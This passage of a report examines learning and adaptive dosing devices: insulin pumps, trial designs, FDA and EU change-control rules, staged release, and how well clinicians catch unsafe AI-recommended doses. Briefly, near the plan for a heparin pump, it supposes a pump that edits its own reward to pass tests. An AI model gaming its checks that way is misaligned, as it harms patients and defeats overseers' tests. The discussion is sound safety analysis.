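| Dose 2: 1 of 3 affected | Dose 2 again | Dose 3 (estimated toxicity 32%) | Dose 2 again (48% chance) |
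| Dose 2: 1 of 6 affected | Dose 3 | Dose 3 (estimated toxicity 27%) | Dose 2 again (33% chance) |

The basic continual reassessment method would skip dose 2 and would still recommend dose 3 just after a patient was harmed, because the 32% estimated for dose 3 is closer to the target than the 16% estimated for dose 2. Trials that use it normally add rules against both moves. Losalka and Scarlett note that earlier trial designs based on Gaussian processes also relied on raising the dose one level at a time, without a formal safety guarantee. Overdose control is the slowest of the three designs here, and if the moderate curve is right, its caution keeps patients on a weaker dose than necessary.

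None of these designs would work for heparin if the side effect being tracked were major bleeding. At a dose that doubled the bleeding rate from 3% to 6%, a 3+3 trial would still move to the next higher dose 96% of the time. A heparin study would have to base escalation on something more common, such as an aPTT above 120 seconds. A few dozen patients could then show which doses produce extreme test results, but measuring the effect on bleeding would still take more than a thousand patients.

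## Adaptive dosing devices in use and in trials

Insulin pumps are the devices in ordinary use most like the imaginary heparin pump. They set doses every few minutes without anyone's approval, and some adjust their own settings to the person wearing them. But they learn about one patient at a time, from doses meant to treat that patient. The regulatory documents for two of these systems do not describe any dose chosen to gather information.

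### Sensor, algorithm and pump

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a sensor, an algorithm and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. The algorithm, running on the pump or a phone, predicts glucose levels and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers through a thin tube under the skin. The next reading reflects that dose and the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

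Most systems on the market are "hybrid", meaning that the user still announces meals. Marc Breton of the University of Virginia (UVA) explains in Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, that this is because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A fully closed-loop system has to detect meals on its own and respond quickly enough to limit the rise.

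A pump that changes its dose every five minutes can still run a locked model. *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues, 2025) states that most insulin-delivery algorithms do not adapt to their users' changing physiology.

The devices that do adapt receive far more data than a heparin pump would. An insulin pump receives as many glucose readings in 20 minutes as a heparin pump would receive aPTT results in a day.

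### What two commercial systems adapt

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, is the more ambitious of the two. Beta Bionics promises "lifelong adaptive learning" in its summary, which the FDA (2023) published when it cleared the iLet's software. The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start. With Control-IQ, the older system used for comparison in the summary, someone has to enter basal rates, an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio and a correction factor.

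The iLet runs three controllers in parallel. One adapts the basal insulin, another handles corrections when glucose is high, and the third sets meal doses. Users announce breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller for them, without counting carbohydrates. The algorithm "learns over time", in the FDA's words, how much insulin each person needs.

Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm adapts less. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the algorithm in June, the pump has an "adaptive rate" that follows the user's insulin history. The Omnipod 5 already had such a rate, which it recalculates at each pod change, at least every three days. The new version also accounts for how the user boluses, so it can deliver more insulin automatically to someone who often skips meal doses.

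| | iLet | Omnipod 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts | Basal, correction and meal doses | The automatic rate, from insulin history and bolus habits |
| How often it sets a dose | Every 5 minutes | Every 5 minutes, using a 60-minute forecast |
| Limits in the summary | 11.5 units an hour basal; 3 units per automatic bolus with a working sensor; 24 units per meal announcement; 30 units for any bolus | Glucose target of 100 to 150 mg/dL; no maximum dose given |
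| If sensor readings stop | Basal insulin based on past needs, plus fingerstick readings the user enters | After 20 minutes, the preset basal rate or the rate based on past use, whichever is lower |

The iLet has limits on single doses and on the basal rate, but the summary lists no limit on the hourly total. Three units every five minutes would add up to 36 units an hour. Protection against a run of automatic boluses presumably depends on the algorithm's own estimate of how much insulin is still active.

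Neither summary describes a dose given as an experiment. Suppose a pump gives 6 units of insulin at breakfast and glucose ends up too high on several mornings. An adaptive pump raises the dose to 6.5 based on a prediction that 6.5 will suit the patient better, whereas an exploring pump might give 9 because it has no data on the effect of that dose. The summaries leave out the equations, so experimental doses can't be ruled out, but nothing in the operation they describe requires them.

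Learning only from ordinary treatment still carries some risk. A sensor that read 30 mg/dL too high for a week could lead an adaptive pump to raise its doses. After the patient replaced the sensor, the pump would keep delivering too much insulin until it readjusted.

MiniMed's Vivera, a fully closed-loop algorithm still in development in March 2026, leaves less margin for error. It detects unannounced meals, estimates the carbohydrate not yet covered by insulin, and picks the largest bolus that a four-hour glucose forecast allows. At its lowest glucose target, 90 mg/dL, a forecast only 20 mg/dL too high would let the patient's glucose fall to 70. Like an exploring optimiser, Vivera regularly doses at the limit of what its model predicts is safe, though it does so to control the meal, not to explore.

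Vivera also adjusts its corrections when a user keeps running low or high. Close Concerns reports on a study of 14 adults, none of whom had severe low glucose. They spent 83% of the time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL, the usual range for insulin pumps) when they announced every meal and 74% when they announced none. Time in range rose over the three weeks without announcements, which the conference report attributes to the algorithm's adaptation. The users may also have changed how they ate, and the study had no control group to separate the two effects.

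AID-BIT, a trial in 16 adults with type 2 diabetes, used a short spell on an automated pump solely to work out how much basal insulin they should inject afterwards. The researchers turned off the algorithm's meal-related functions, so it could adjust only the basal rate. Time in range rose by about 20 percentage points to 67%, with no increase in low glucose, and stayed stable once patients went back to injections. The pump therefore provided useful dosing information without giving experimental doses. However, patients whose injections were adjusted using a glucose sensor improved by similar amounts, so the trial gives little reason to think the pump was necessary.

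### Time in range and low glucose

Strong evidence shows that automated insulin delivery improves glucose control. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants in which automated delivery added 11.74 percentage points to time in range, or nearly three hours a day. For type 2 diabetes, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 patients and found that time in range rose by 22 percentage points while time with low glucose hardly changed.

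These averages mix systems that adapt with systems that don't, whereas the main iLet trial tested a single device. It assigned 440 adults and children with type 1 diabetes at 16 US centres to the iLet or their usual care for 13 weeks. The usual-care group included people who already used other insulin pumps. The University of Washington's *Study* reports that iLet users spent 11% more time in range than the usual-care group.

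Time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups. The trial's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gives 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. With so few episodes in 13 weeks, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but a real increase remains possible.

The Omnipod 6 trial, called STRIVE, compared the new algorithm with the old one. Its 132 participants, 98 with type 1 diabetes and 34 with type 2, used each system for four weeks in random order. Within the margins the company had set, the new algorithm was no worse on time in range or low glucose, and several secondary measures improved.

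An extension of four to six weeks then tested the new adaptive feature. Participants tried to give themselves no more than three boluses a day, which cut manual boluses by nearly half. The algorithm delivered more insulin to compensate, and low glucose stayed within the set margin of the earlier Omnipod 5 results. This is encouraging for a pump that increases its own doses, although the extension had no comparison group of its own.

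Nobody in STRIVE had severe low glucose. If every participant completed the extension, the trial covered 20 to 25 patient-years on the new algorithm. Zero episodes in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as 12 to 15 per 100 patient-years. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, which tested two older MiniMed pumps, reported a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years. STRIVE could therefore have missed a severalfold increase over that rate.

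Pooling trials only partly solves the problem. The interval around Ali and colleagues' estimate for severe low glucose in type 2 diabetes runs from about a fifth of the odds under conventional treatment to 21 times those odds. They also found that adverse events of all kinds were 61% more common with automated delivery. The estimated increase in serious adverse events was also 61%, but its interval included no difference.

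### When the software causes the overdose

Trial reports usually sort adverse events by whether the device malfunctioned. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device data, lists three episodes of severe low glucose in the main Omnipod 5 study, none attributed to the system. It also lists one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of having too little insulin, with a suspected fault where the tube enters the skin.

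This way of sorting works well for a broken pump or a bad sensor but less well for an adaptive dose. A pump that has gradually learned too high a rate will deliver that rate as designed, so an investigator looking for a malfunction will not find one. To spot the problem, the investigator would need to compare the learned rate with what the patient needed that week.

Dosing software that doesn't learn can also cause an overdose. In December 2023, Insulet warned users of its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones that the bolus calculator could drop a decimal point if it was the first character they typed. Someone who changed a dose to .5 units could get 5. A better sensor or pump would not have prevented the error, because it was in the dosing software. A cap of 30 units would not have prevented it either, because 5 units is an ordinary dose for many people, though a dangerous one for a small child.

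### Virginia's reinforcement-learning feature

The University of Virginia has put a dosing feature trained by reinforcement learning into an insulin system for people. The feature is a version of "bolus priming", in which the system gives a quick extra dose when glucose starts to rise as it does after a meal, without waiting for the user to announce anything. *Evaluation of The Postprandial Impact of Automated Priming Bolus (2022)*, a protocol from the same university, had already described a plan to compare a fully automated controller with and without an earlier priming system.

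In the newer version, reinforcement learning shapes how much insulin the priming dose contains. The researchers added it to AIDANET, the university's existing controller, and a computer simulation helped them get the FDA's permission to test it. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a three-week trial in 16 adults with type 1 diabetes:

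- In the first week, they used the standard AIDANET system at home.
- In the second, they stayed at a supervised site and used the standard and the new version for 18 hours each. Half started with the standard version and half with the new one.
- In the third, they used the new version at home while staff monitored them remotely.

The supervised sessions ran from 6 pm to noon the next day, so each covered a dinner, a night and a breakfast. The main outcome was time in range during those sessions.

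The trial had safeguards that a hospital could not easily copy for heparin. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, each participant needed a companion who knew what to do about severe low glucose and lived with them or within about 30 minutes of them. The researchers excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year, and anyone with advanced kidney disease. A heparin trial with a similar rule on kidney disease would exclude many of the people who still receive the drug.

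### Whether the Virginia feature learns during use

Public descriptions suggest that the feature finished learning before participants used it. The registry record, as copied by Syfrah (2024), describes it as "trained" by reinforcement learning. The feature uses the past three days of glucose and insulin data to choose a dose, whereas the older version uses only the last 30 minutes.

A fixed policy that uses three days of data can look as if it is learning. If a participant's glucose had risen sharply after dinner on Monday and Tuesday, the feature could give a larger dose on Wednesday while still following the rule the researchers installed. The record doesn't describe any update to the policy during the trial, or any dose given to gather information.

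Boris Kovatchev, who founded the Virginia centre and helped lead the trial, has also said that such learning would come later. In *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, a Consultant360 interview about an earlier AI version of the university's controller, he says the next step is an algorithm that learns from a particular person's data "as it goes".

Other parts of AIDANET adapt to the user, even if the priming policy is fixed. Close Concerns describes a module that checks how well the system has been working and adjusts its dosing to the user's recent glucose responses.

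Another part of AIDANET is a neural network that replaces a conventional control algorithm and takes up about 11 kilobytes instead of 3,500. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Copying a trusted controller this closely leaves the network no room to try something new. In a pilot trial with six adults, the network kept glucose in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements, and glucose was low 1.6% of the time.

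The priming trial's registry record contains no results, as it dates from May 2025, when the trial was still recruiting. Even perfect results would be weak evidence about rare harm. The 16 participants would each eat two supervised meals on the new version, for a total of 32. If none led to a dangerous low, the true rate could still be around 9% of meals. The week at home would add roughly 340 meals, at three a day, and if none of those led to a dangerous low either, the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who eats three meals a day would have a dangerous low about once a month.

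A reinforcement-learning system had dosed people before the Virginia trial. *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning (2019)* cites earlier work by Moore and colleagues on propofol, an anaesthetic, in which the system performed acceptably in healthy volunteers. That system had also first learned on simulated patients. Propofol suits such a test because its effect appears within minutes and an anaesthetist can stand by to take over.

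### The longer Virginia studies

A larger study tests the AI priming feature for longer. *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, Tundra Space's copy of the study's registry record, lists 50 adults who use their own hybrid system for two weeks, AIDANET with standard priming for two weeks and AIDANET with AI priming for four. A UVA Health recruitment notice lists about nine weeks of participation and 12 visits, mostly by phone or video. The study was due to start around the beginning of May 2026 and finish in April 2027.

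According to the record, the priming relies on "AI learning of meal patterns". This could mean that the researchers trained the feature on meal patterns in advance or that it keeps learning each user's patterns. Four weeks would be long enough for continued learning to make a visible difference, so week-by-week results would be more informative than a single average.

A separate Virginia project comes closer to a continuously learning device. The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researcher Awarded Nearly $1 Million Grant to Advance AI-Driven Diabetes Technology* (2026) describes software called ABX, designed to "continuously adapt" and give mealtime insulin without the user announcing meals. The researchers plan a 20-week study in 48 adolescents and young adults, who will first use their usual pump with and without ABX and later try a version that refines its dosing decisions over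 time. The grant runs until February 2031.

If ABX learns only from each user's own data, a mistake in what it learns would affect only that user, unlike with the heparin pump. The announcement uses the word "adapt" but does not make clear whether any doses will be exploratory, which will matter more.

### Learned doses that a person checks

*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Beijing of 119 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. For 59 of them, a learning-based algorithm used glucose sensor data to calculate the dose before each meal, under a physician's supervision. For the other 60, physicians decided the doses in the usual way.

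Time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% without it. The median difference was 1.33 percentage points higher with the algorithm, with an interval from 6 points worse to nearly 11 points better. The researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of up to 7.5 points would count as "noninferior", and the algorithm met that standard. The typical patient in both groups spent no time below 54 mg/dL.

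This is good evidence that such an algorithm can help doctors without making treatment much worse, but weak evidence about a device working alone, because a doctor could catch a bad dose before the patient injected it. To judge the algorithm itself, we would need to know how often the doctors overruled it and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a smaller trial in which 30 patients, rather than a pump, adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. One group followed weekly recommendations from an algorithm, and their time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. The other group monitored their own blood sugar, and their time in range rose from 50.2% to 55.3%.

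The 16-point gap between the two improvements is large, but some of the gain may come from the continuous glucose monitor that accompanied the recommendations, because people who can see their glucose all day often eat and dose differently. Weekly recommendations also adjust dosing far less often than a pump does, which leaves time to notice that a change was a mistake before making another.

### Heparin without a continuous sensor

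Hospitals have no continuous heparin sensor in routine use, but some heart surgery teams use a machine called the Hepcon. It mixes samples of the patient's blood with known amounts of heparin, measures how long each takes to clot and calculates the dose needed to reach a target. It is not a closed-loop device, because staff decide whether to give the dose. A learning pump would benefit from the Hepcon's ability to test very high heparin concentrations on blood in a cartridge, without harming the patient.

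The cartridge shows how the patient's blood responds to heparin, but not how fast the body will clear it. A pump could therefore use such tests to reduce one of the two main uncertainties about a large bolus, but it would still have to dose cautiously because the clearance rate is uncertain.

### A system that did explore on trial participants

Oralytics, a phone app that reminds people to brush their teeth, kept learning from its users during a clinical trial, which none of these dosing devices is known to do. Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues ran the trial in 2023 and 2024 with about 80 dental patients in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, before each participant's usual brushing times, the software decided whether to send a message. An electric toothbrush then recorded the participant's brushing.

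The software made decisions using a form of Thompson sampling and updated its policy once a week with pooled data from all participants. A message that failed with one person could therefore change what another received the following week, as with Monday's and Tuesday's patients in the heparin example. The software made roughly 11,000 decisions during the trial.

The researchers kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%, even when the algorithm strongly favored one choice, so that the data would include enough of both choices to measure afterwards whether the messages worked. Hospital heparin records often lack this overlap. The researchers also tested the algorithm in simulations before the trial, used earlier brushing data to set its starting estimates, and reduced its reward when it sent too many messages. During the trial, automatic checks alerted staff to faults, and the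 system could switch to a simpler method of choosing if the learning software failed.

Most of these safeguards would suit a heparin pump, but the 20% floor would not. In Oralytics, the floor means some people get a reminder they don't need or miss one that would have helped. With the same floor, a pump choosing between a standard bolus and a much larger one would have to give the larger bolus to at least one patient in five, even after it had good evidence that this dose caused bleeding.

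## Approval, monitoring and clinicians' checks

Suppose a heparin pump starts every infusion at 18 units per kilogram per hour, and its records suggest that 19 would bring patients into range sooner. For an 80 kg patient, the increase would add 80 units an hour to an infusion of 1,440. That is tiny compared with a 20,000-unit bolus, but the pump would apply it to everyone it treats. US regulators allow some devices to make such a change without a new review if the maker described it in advance, and EU law has a similar provision.

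### US rules for devices that set their own doses

The FDA calls a machine that adjusts treatment automatically from sensor readings a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. Its main guidance on these devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), accepts automatic dosing and recommends dose limits, a fallback mode for faults, and a log of doses and clinicians' interventions. The recommendations are not binding, so a maker can meet the legal requirements in another way.

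Some of the FDA's advice applies well to heparin. The agency recommends that a device show how much drug it is giving and has given. Without that display, a device that keeps test results steady can hide a patient's deterioration, because the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. If a patient became resistant to heparin and the pump raised the infusion by half over a day, every aPTT could stay in range while the nurse saw nothing wrong. The FDA also tells designers to allow for users' reaction time when a fallback mode needs someone to respond.

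The agency states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning in the guidance, and it asks makers to discuss such designs with its staff. Makers should describe the model and its training, and show that the data represent the intended patients. The guidance does not specify what evidence a device needs if its algorithm changes after sale. It may not cover a heparin pump that relies on laboratory tests, because it defines the sensor as a component of the device.

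Insulin software has a clearer regulatory route. In December 2019, the FDA created a category called the interoperable automated glycemic controller, for software that automatically calculates drug doses from glucose readings and other information. The category is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. New products go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

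Devices in this category must also meet extra requirements called special controls. According to MobiHealthNews, these cover interoperability, cybersecurity and clinical relevance. The outlet also quotes an FDA warning that a system can still calculate wrong doses after passing a reliability assessment. The category allows devices that adapt, such as the iLet.

A heparin pump would fall outside this category because it does not control glucose. With no similar device for comparison, the pump would probably need premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, or a De Novo request, the route for new types of device with lower risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it writes special controls for the new type.

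### Change control plans

US manufacturers must normally get the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Raising every patient's starting infusion would probably be such a change. Under a law passed in 2022, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then introduce the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one.

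FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends submitting a description of the planned changes, a method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 version has the same three parts and explains them at length. The 2024 version covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes to itself, which it calls "continuous learning".

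In the 2024 text, the FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates and suggests that makers set boundaries for the updates, but it doesn't specify how wide those boundaries can be. It asks for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "adjust the starting infusion within 16 to 20 units per kilogram per hour" might be specific enough, while "improve heparin dosing" would be too vague.

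The maker should test each new version against both the original device and the version it replaces. If a new version only has to keep time in range within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, time in range could fall by 20 points over ten updates without any update failing. Applying the same 2-point limit to the comparison with the original would prevent that.

If a change fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and leave the change out. The guidance is optional, but makers must follow an approved plan. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

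Frequent updates make it more likely that a harmful change will eventually pass testing by luck. If a pump proposed one harmful change a week and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be about 93%. Reusing the same test patients is also a problem, because developers gradually learn which changes happen to score well on them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

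The 2024 guidance describes six hypothetical devices, none of which gives patients a drug autonomously. The closest is software that recommends ventilator settings for a clinician to enter. In one scenario, its maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition at particular hospitals, checks outcomes and adverse events as planned, and releases the update without a new submission. In another, the maker has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission even though the plan listed the change to the software. The maker of a heparin pump could also need a new submission if a hospital laboratory switched aPTT reagents during testing.

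In another hypothetical example, the maker of an imaging system packaged with a drug wants to change the drug's dosing regimen in a way its plan did not mention, and the FDA requires a new submission. This does not settle how the FDA would treat a pump whose purpose is to vary the dose. But under the closed-loop guidance, makers should explain how a device keeps to the drug's labelling, including the maximum rate, so the FDA would probably resist a plan that let a pump exceed heparin's labelled doses.

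The guidance does not address exploration directly, but it says planned changes should be "intended to maintain or improve" the device's safety or effectiveness. A dose given partly to gather information does not clearly fit that description and looks more like research. The FDA also asks whether the maker's data collection follows the rules on clinical investigations and protecting human subjects. An approved plan would therefore not necessarily allow a pump to experiment on patients.

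### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it would for a heparin pump. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The 19-unit infusion could go ahead on that basis, much as it could under an American plan.

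Article 15 also requires makers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a few bad results might cause a pump to wrongly lower its heparin dose for older patients. It would then collect no more results at the standard dose, so it would never correct the error. The Act does not set a maximum range for predetermined changes or specify whether a device may explore.

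These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, they apply from December 2, 2027. The European Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

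Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue that the EU Act and a 2025 FDA draft on AI devices focus oversight mainly on the product. They want oversight to also check whether a system should keep its authority over a particular patient. For example, a pump could meet every target in its plan and still be unsafe for a patient whose kidneys fail during treatment.

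### A plan for the heparin pump

The plan below is for a pump that starts with a bolus of 80 units per kilogram and an infusion of 18. The values are invented and are not clinical recommendations.

| Setting | Permitted range | Largest change per update | Test the change must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting infusion | 16 to 20 units/kg an hour | 1 unit | No more results above 120 seconds than the original version in simulated patients who clear heparin slowly |
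| First bolus | 60 to 80 units/kg | 5 units | No more patients below range at six hours than with the original version |
| Size of infusion changes after an aPTT | Within 20% of the hospital's chart | 5% | No repeated swings between high and low results |
| Time until the next aPTT | 4 to 6 hours | 1 hour | The laboratory can return results in time |

The plan should also list what the pump cannot change, including its target range, its hard dose limits, its reward and the tests. A pump that could edit its own reward could pass a test by changing what counts as success. Liu and Liu similarly propose that a clinical AI system should be unable to change its own permissions or the thresholds its supervisor uses.

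A combination of settings could be dangerous even if each setting stayed within its bounds. A pump with the highest starting infusion, the largest bolus and the biggest increases would dose more aggressively than a pump with only one of these. The FDA asks makers to assess the cumulative effect of their planned changes. With four settings, the maker could test the 16 combinations of lowest and highest values before release, although the worst combination might include intermediate values.

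The maker would also have to say whether an update goes to every pump or only to some. If the evidence for 19 units came from one hospital, starting there would be safer, because another hospital's laboratory might get a different reading for the same heparin level.

### Silent running

The proposed change is within the plan's bounds. If it also passes the tests on simulated patients and old records, the next stage is silent running, in which the new version calculates doses for real patients but does not deliver them. The current version continues to treat everyone.

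Silent running can reveal software faults, missing data and recommendations that exceed the hard limits. It also shows which patients the two versions would treat most differently, so a pharmacist can review those cases first. The maker can also check the new version's forecasts by having it predict each aPTT from the doses the patient actually received.

However, silent running cannot show what 19 units would have done, because every patient received 18. The recommendations also become harder to interpret after the two versions first disagree. Suppose a patient on 18 units has an aPTT of 58 seconds at six hours, and the silent version recommends an increase. On 19 units, the result might have been 66, and the same version would have left the infusion alone. The log would contain an increase that the new version would not have made if it had been controlling the infusion. The first disagreement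 for each patient is the easiest to judge, because the two versions could not yet have led to different results.

### Staged release and stopping rules

Someone must eventually receive the new dose. A staged release starts with few patients and close supervision, then expands if results are acceptable. Suppose that on the current version, 10% of patients have at least one aPTT above 120 seconds. The maker could set these rules in advance:

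| Stage | Patients | Return to the old version when | Chance of returning if the true rate is still 10% | Chance of returning if it has doubled to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ward, with a nurse confirming each dose | 20 | A 5th patient exceeds 120 seconds | 4% | 37% |
| The rest of the hospital | 100 | A 17th patient exceeds 120 seconds | 2% | 81% |

The first stage would probably miss a doubling of the rate, but it would usually catch a much worse version. If the true rate were 30%, the fifth case would appear within 20 patients about three times in four. Together, the two stages would catch a doubling about 88% of the time. Wider release would still need monitoring, partly because 120 patients are far too few to measure a change in major bleeding.

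A major bleed should pause new enrolments while staff compare the doses given with those the old version would have chosen. If 3% of patients on heparin have a major bleed anyway, the chance of at least one among 120 patients is about 97%, so ending the release after a single bleed would reject almost every new version, however good. A dose above a hard limit should end the release immediately, because it means that the safety software has failed.

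The plan also needs a rule for reversing a change that doesn't help. If patients on 19 units reached the range no sooner than before, the pump should return to 18, since the extra heparin could add risk without benefit. Randomly assigning patients to the two versions during the same weeks would give a fairer comparison than using last year's patients.

If a pump is returned to its earlier software version during treatment, the restored software could treat the patient as newly admitted and give a second starting bolus. It would need the record of every dose already delivered and all of its own earlier settings. The FDA's closed-loop guidance addresses a similar problem after staff have taken over from a device. Before automatic dosing resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter the treatment they gave in the meantime.

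The change-control guidance includes questions for makers about how they will track adverse events for each update and whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version, but makers set the numbers themselves.

### Whether clinicians catch unsafe doses

A nurse's confirmation protects patients only if the nurse recognises a bad dose. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) tested how well intensive-care doctors recognise bad doses. Thirty-eight doctors did a simulated ward round at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation.

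The researchers had written the recommendations. Each doctor saw six, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors believed that the system had done well on past records but had not yet been tested prospectively. After each case, they said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and would have allowed about 13 of 76. The figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a senior or second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that such a request would usually lead to rejection, but no senior doctor reviewed those cases. Junior doctors asked for another opinion in 65% of cases and senior doctors in 25%.

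The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Unsafe doses should be much rarer in a hospital than in this experiment, where they made up a third of the recommendations. If 1% of 10,000 recommended doses were unsafe, doctors who stopped doses at the same rates would stop 83 unsafe doses and about 2,870 safe ones. They might soon start to dismiss their own doubts, or the hospital might stop asking them to check doses. The rate of unnecessary stops could be lower for heparin because staff can compare the dose with a dosing chart, whereas doctors disagree widely about doses in sepsis.

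Only 19 of the doctors had usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but they did not spend more time on the AI's explanations or look back significantly more at the patient's charts and monitor. This is weak support for relying on explanations to expose a bad dose.

Other people can also weaken the check. In one unsafe case per doctor, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision, but two junior doctors who had intended to stop the dose agreed to let it through.

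The study gives good evidence that doctors notice many gross errors when they have time to examine each patient. The experiment took about an hour for six patients, and the doctors knew that researchers were watching. The study gives much weaker evidence about errors such as a starting infusion that is 10% too high. Such a dose could look reasonable to every nurse who confirmed it, and the harm might appear only in the results of hundreds of patients.

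### Approving frequent doses

An insulin pump that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a nurse took 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals for a single patient would take almost two and a half hours a day. The nurse would also have little new information for judging most of them. In the hospital-pump data from Souza and colleagues, staff overrode more than nine in ten soft-limit warnings, and those warnings came far less often than every five minutes.

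The risk that clinicians miss at least one unsafe dose also grows with the number of unsafe doses. If they had an 83% chance of stopping each of ten unsafe doses, and the chances were independent, they would stop all ten only about 16% of the time. In practice, a clinician who spots the first unsafe dose will probably check the next one more carefully, and a clinician who accepts it may accept the rest for the same reason.

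A reviewer who judges every single dose perfectly can still miss a dangerous sequence. Liu and Liu describe an imaginary patient on warfarin who is travelling when a blood test is due. An AI system reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last INR was in the therapeutic range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task removes the only reminder, and nobody is responsible for making sure the test happens.

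Liu and Liu propose concentrating human review on the points where a patient's treatment could change course. The system's permissions should narrow automatically when conditions no longer justify them, without waiting for someone to answer an alert. For example, a heparin pump could lose permission to give boluses or raise the infusion rate once the patient's latest aPTT was more than eight hours old. Software outside the learning system would enforce the restriction, and a named clinician would have to accept responsibility for the next decision. Liu and Liu acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this approach to work better than existing safeguards.

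Heparin dosing is easier to supervise than insulin dosing. A pump that changed the infusion only after an aPTT result would make about four decisions a day, so a nurse could reasonably confirm each one, and a second person could check every bolus. If the same pump adjusted its rate every few minutes from a forecast, staff would have to approve limits and review trends instead of confirming each change.

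### The case for and against locked models

A locked pump avoids many of these problems. It cannot explore on its own or learn a bad strategy between reviews, and staff always know which version treated a patient who bled. It can still adjust the infusion to each patient's test results.

The usual objection to locking a model is that it becomes outdated as patients and practice change. Suppose a hospital starts to reserve heparin for patients with severe kidney disease, who clear it more slowly. A starting infusion of 18 units might now be too high for most of them. A learning pump could lower the starting rate for new patients based on earlier patients' aPTT results, whereas a locked pump would start each new patient at 18 units and correct the rate only after the first test.

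Continuous learning does not solve every such problem. If the laboratory adopts a reagent that makes every aPTT read 15% longer, a patient whose result was 90 seconds will now get about 104. A locked pump with a ceiling of 100 will then reduce the heparin, leaving the patient less protected against clots. A learning pump with a target of 60 to 100 seconds will do the same, because its reward is calculated from the same misleading result, so someone has to update either pump when the test changes.

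The maker could also retrain a locked model every few months, or whenever monitoring detects a drift in the data. This would delay the use of new evidence by weeks or months. The delay matters little for heparin, because a hospital with 500 patients a year treats only about ten a week, too few to justify a new dosing policy each week.

A stronger objection to locking is that it would gradually reduce the variation in recorded doses, which offline learning depends on. Clinicians now vary their doses, but if every hospital used the same locked pump, similar patients would receive the same dose. Retraining on those records could correct a dose that worked badly but might never reveal a better one. A trial could restore the variation by randomly assigning consenting patients to 18 or 19 units, with both doses fixed in advance and the pump locked throughout.
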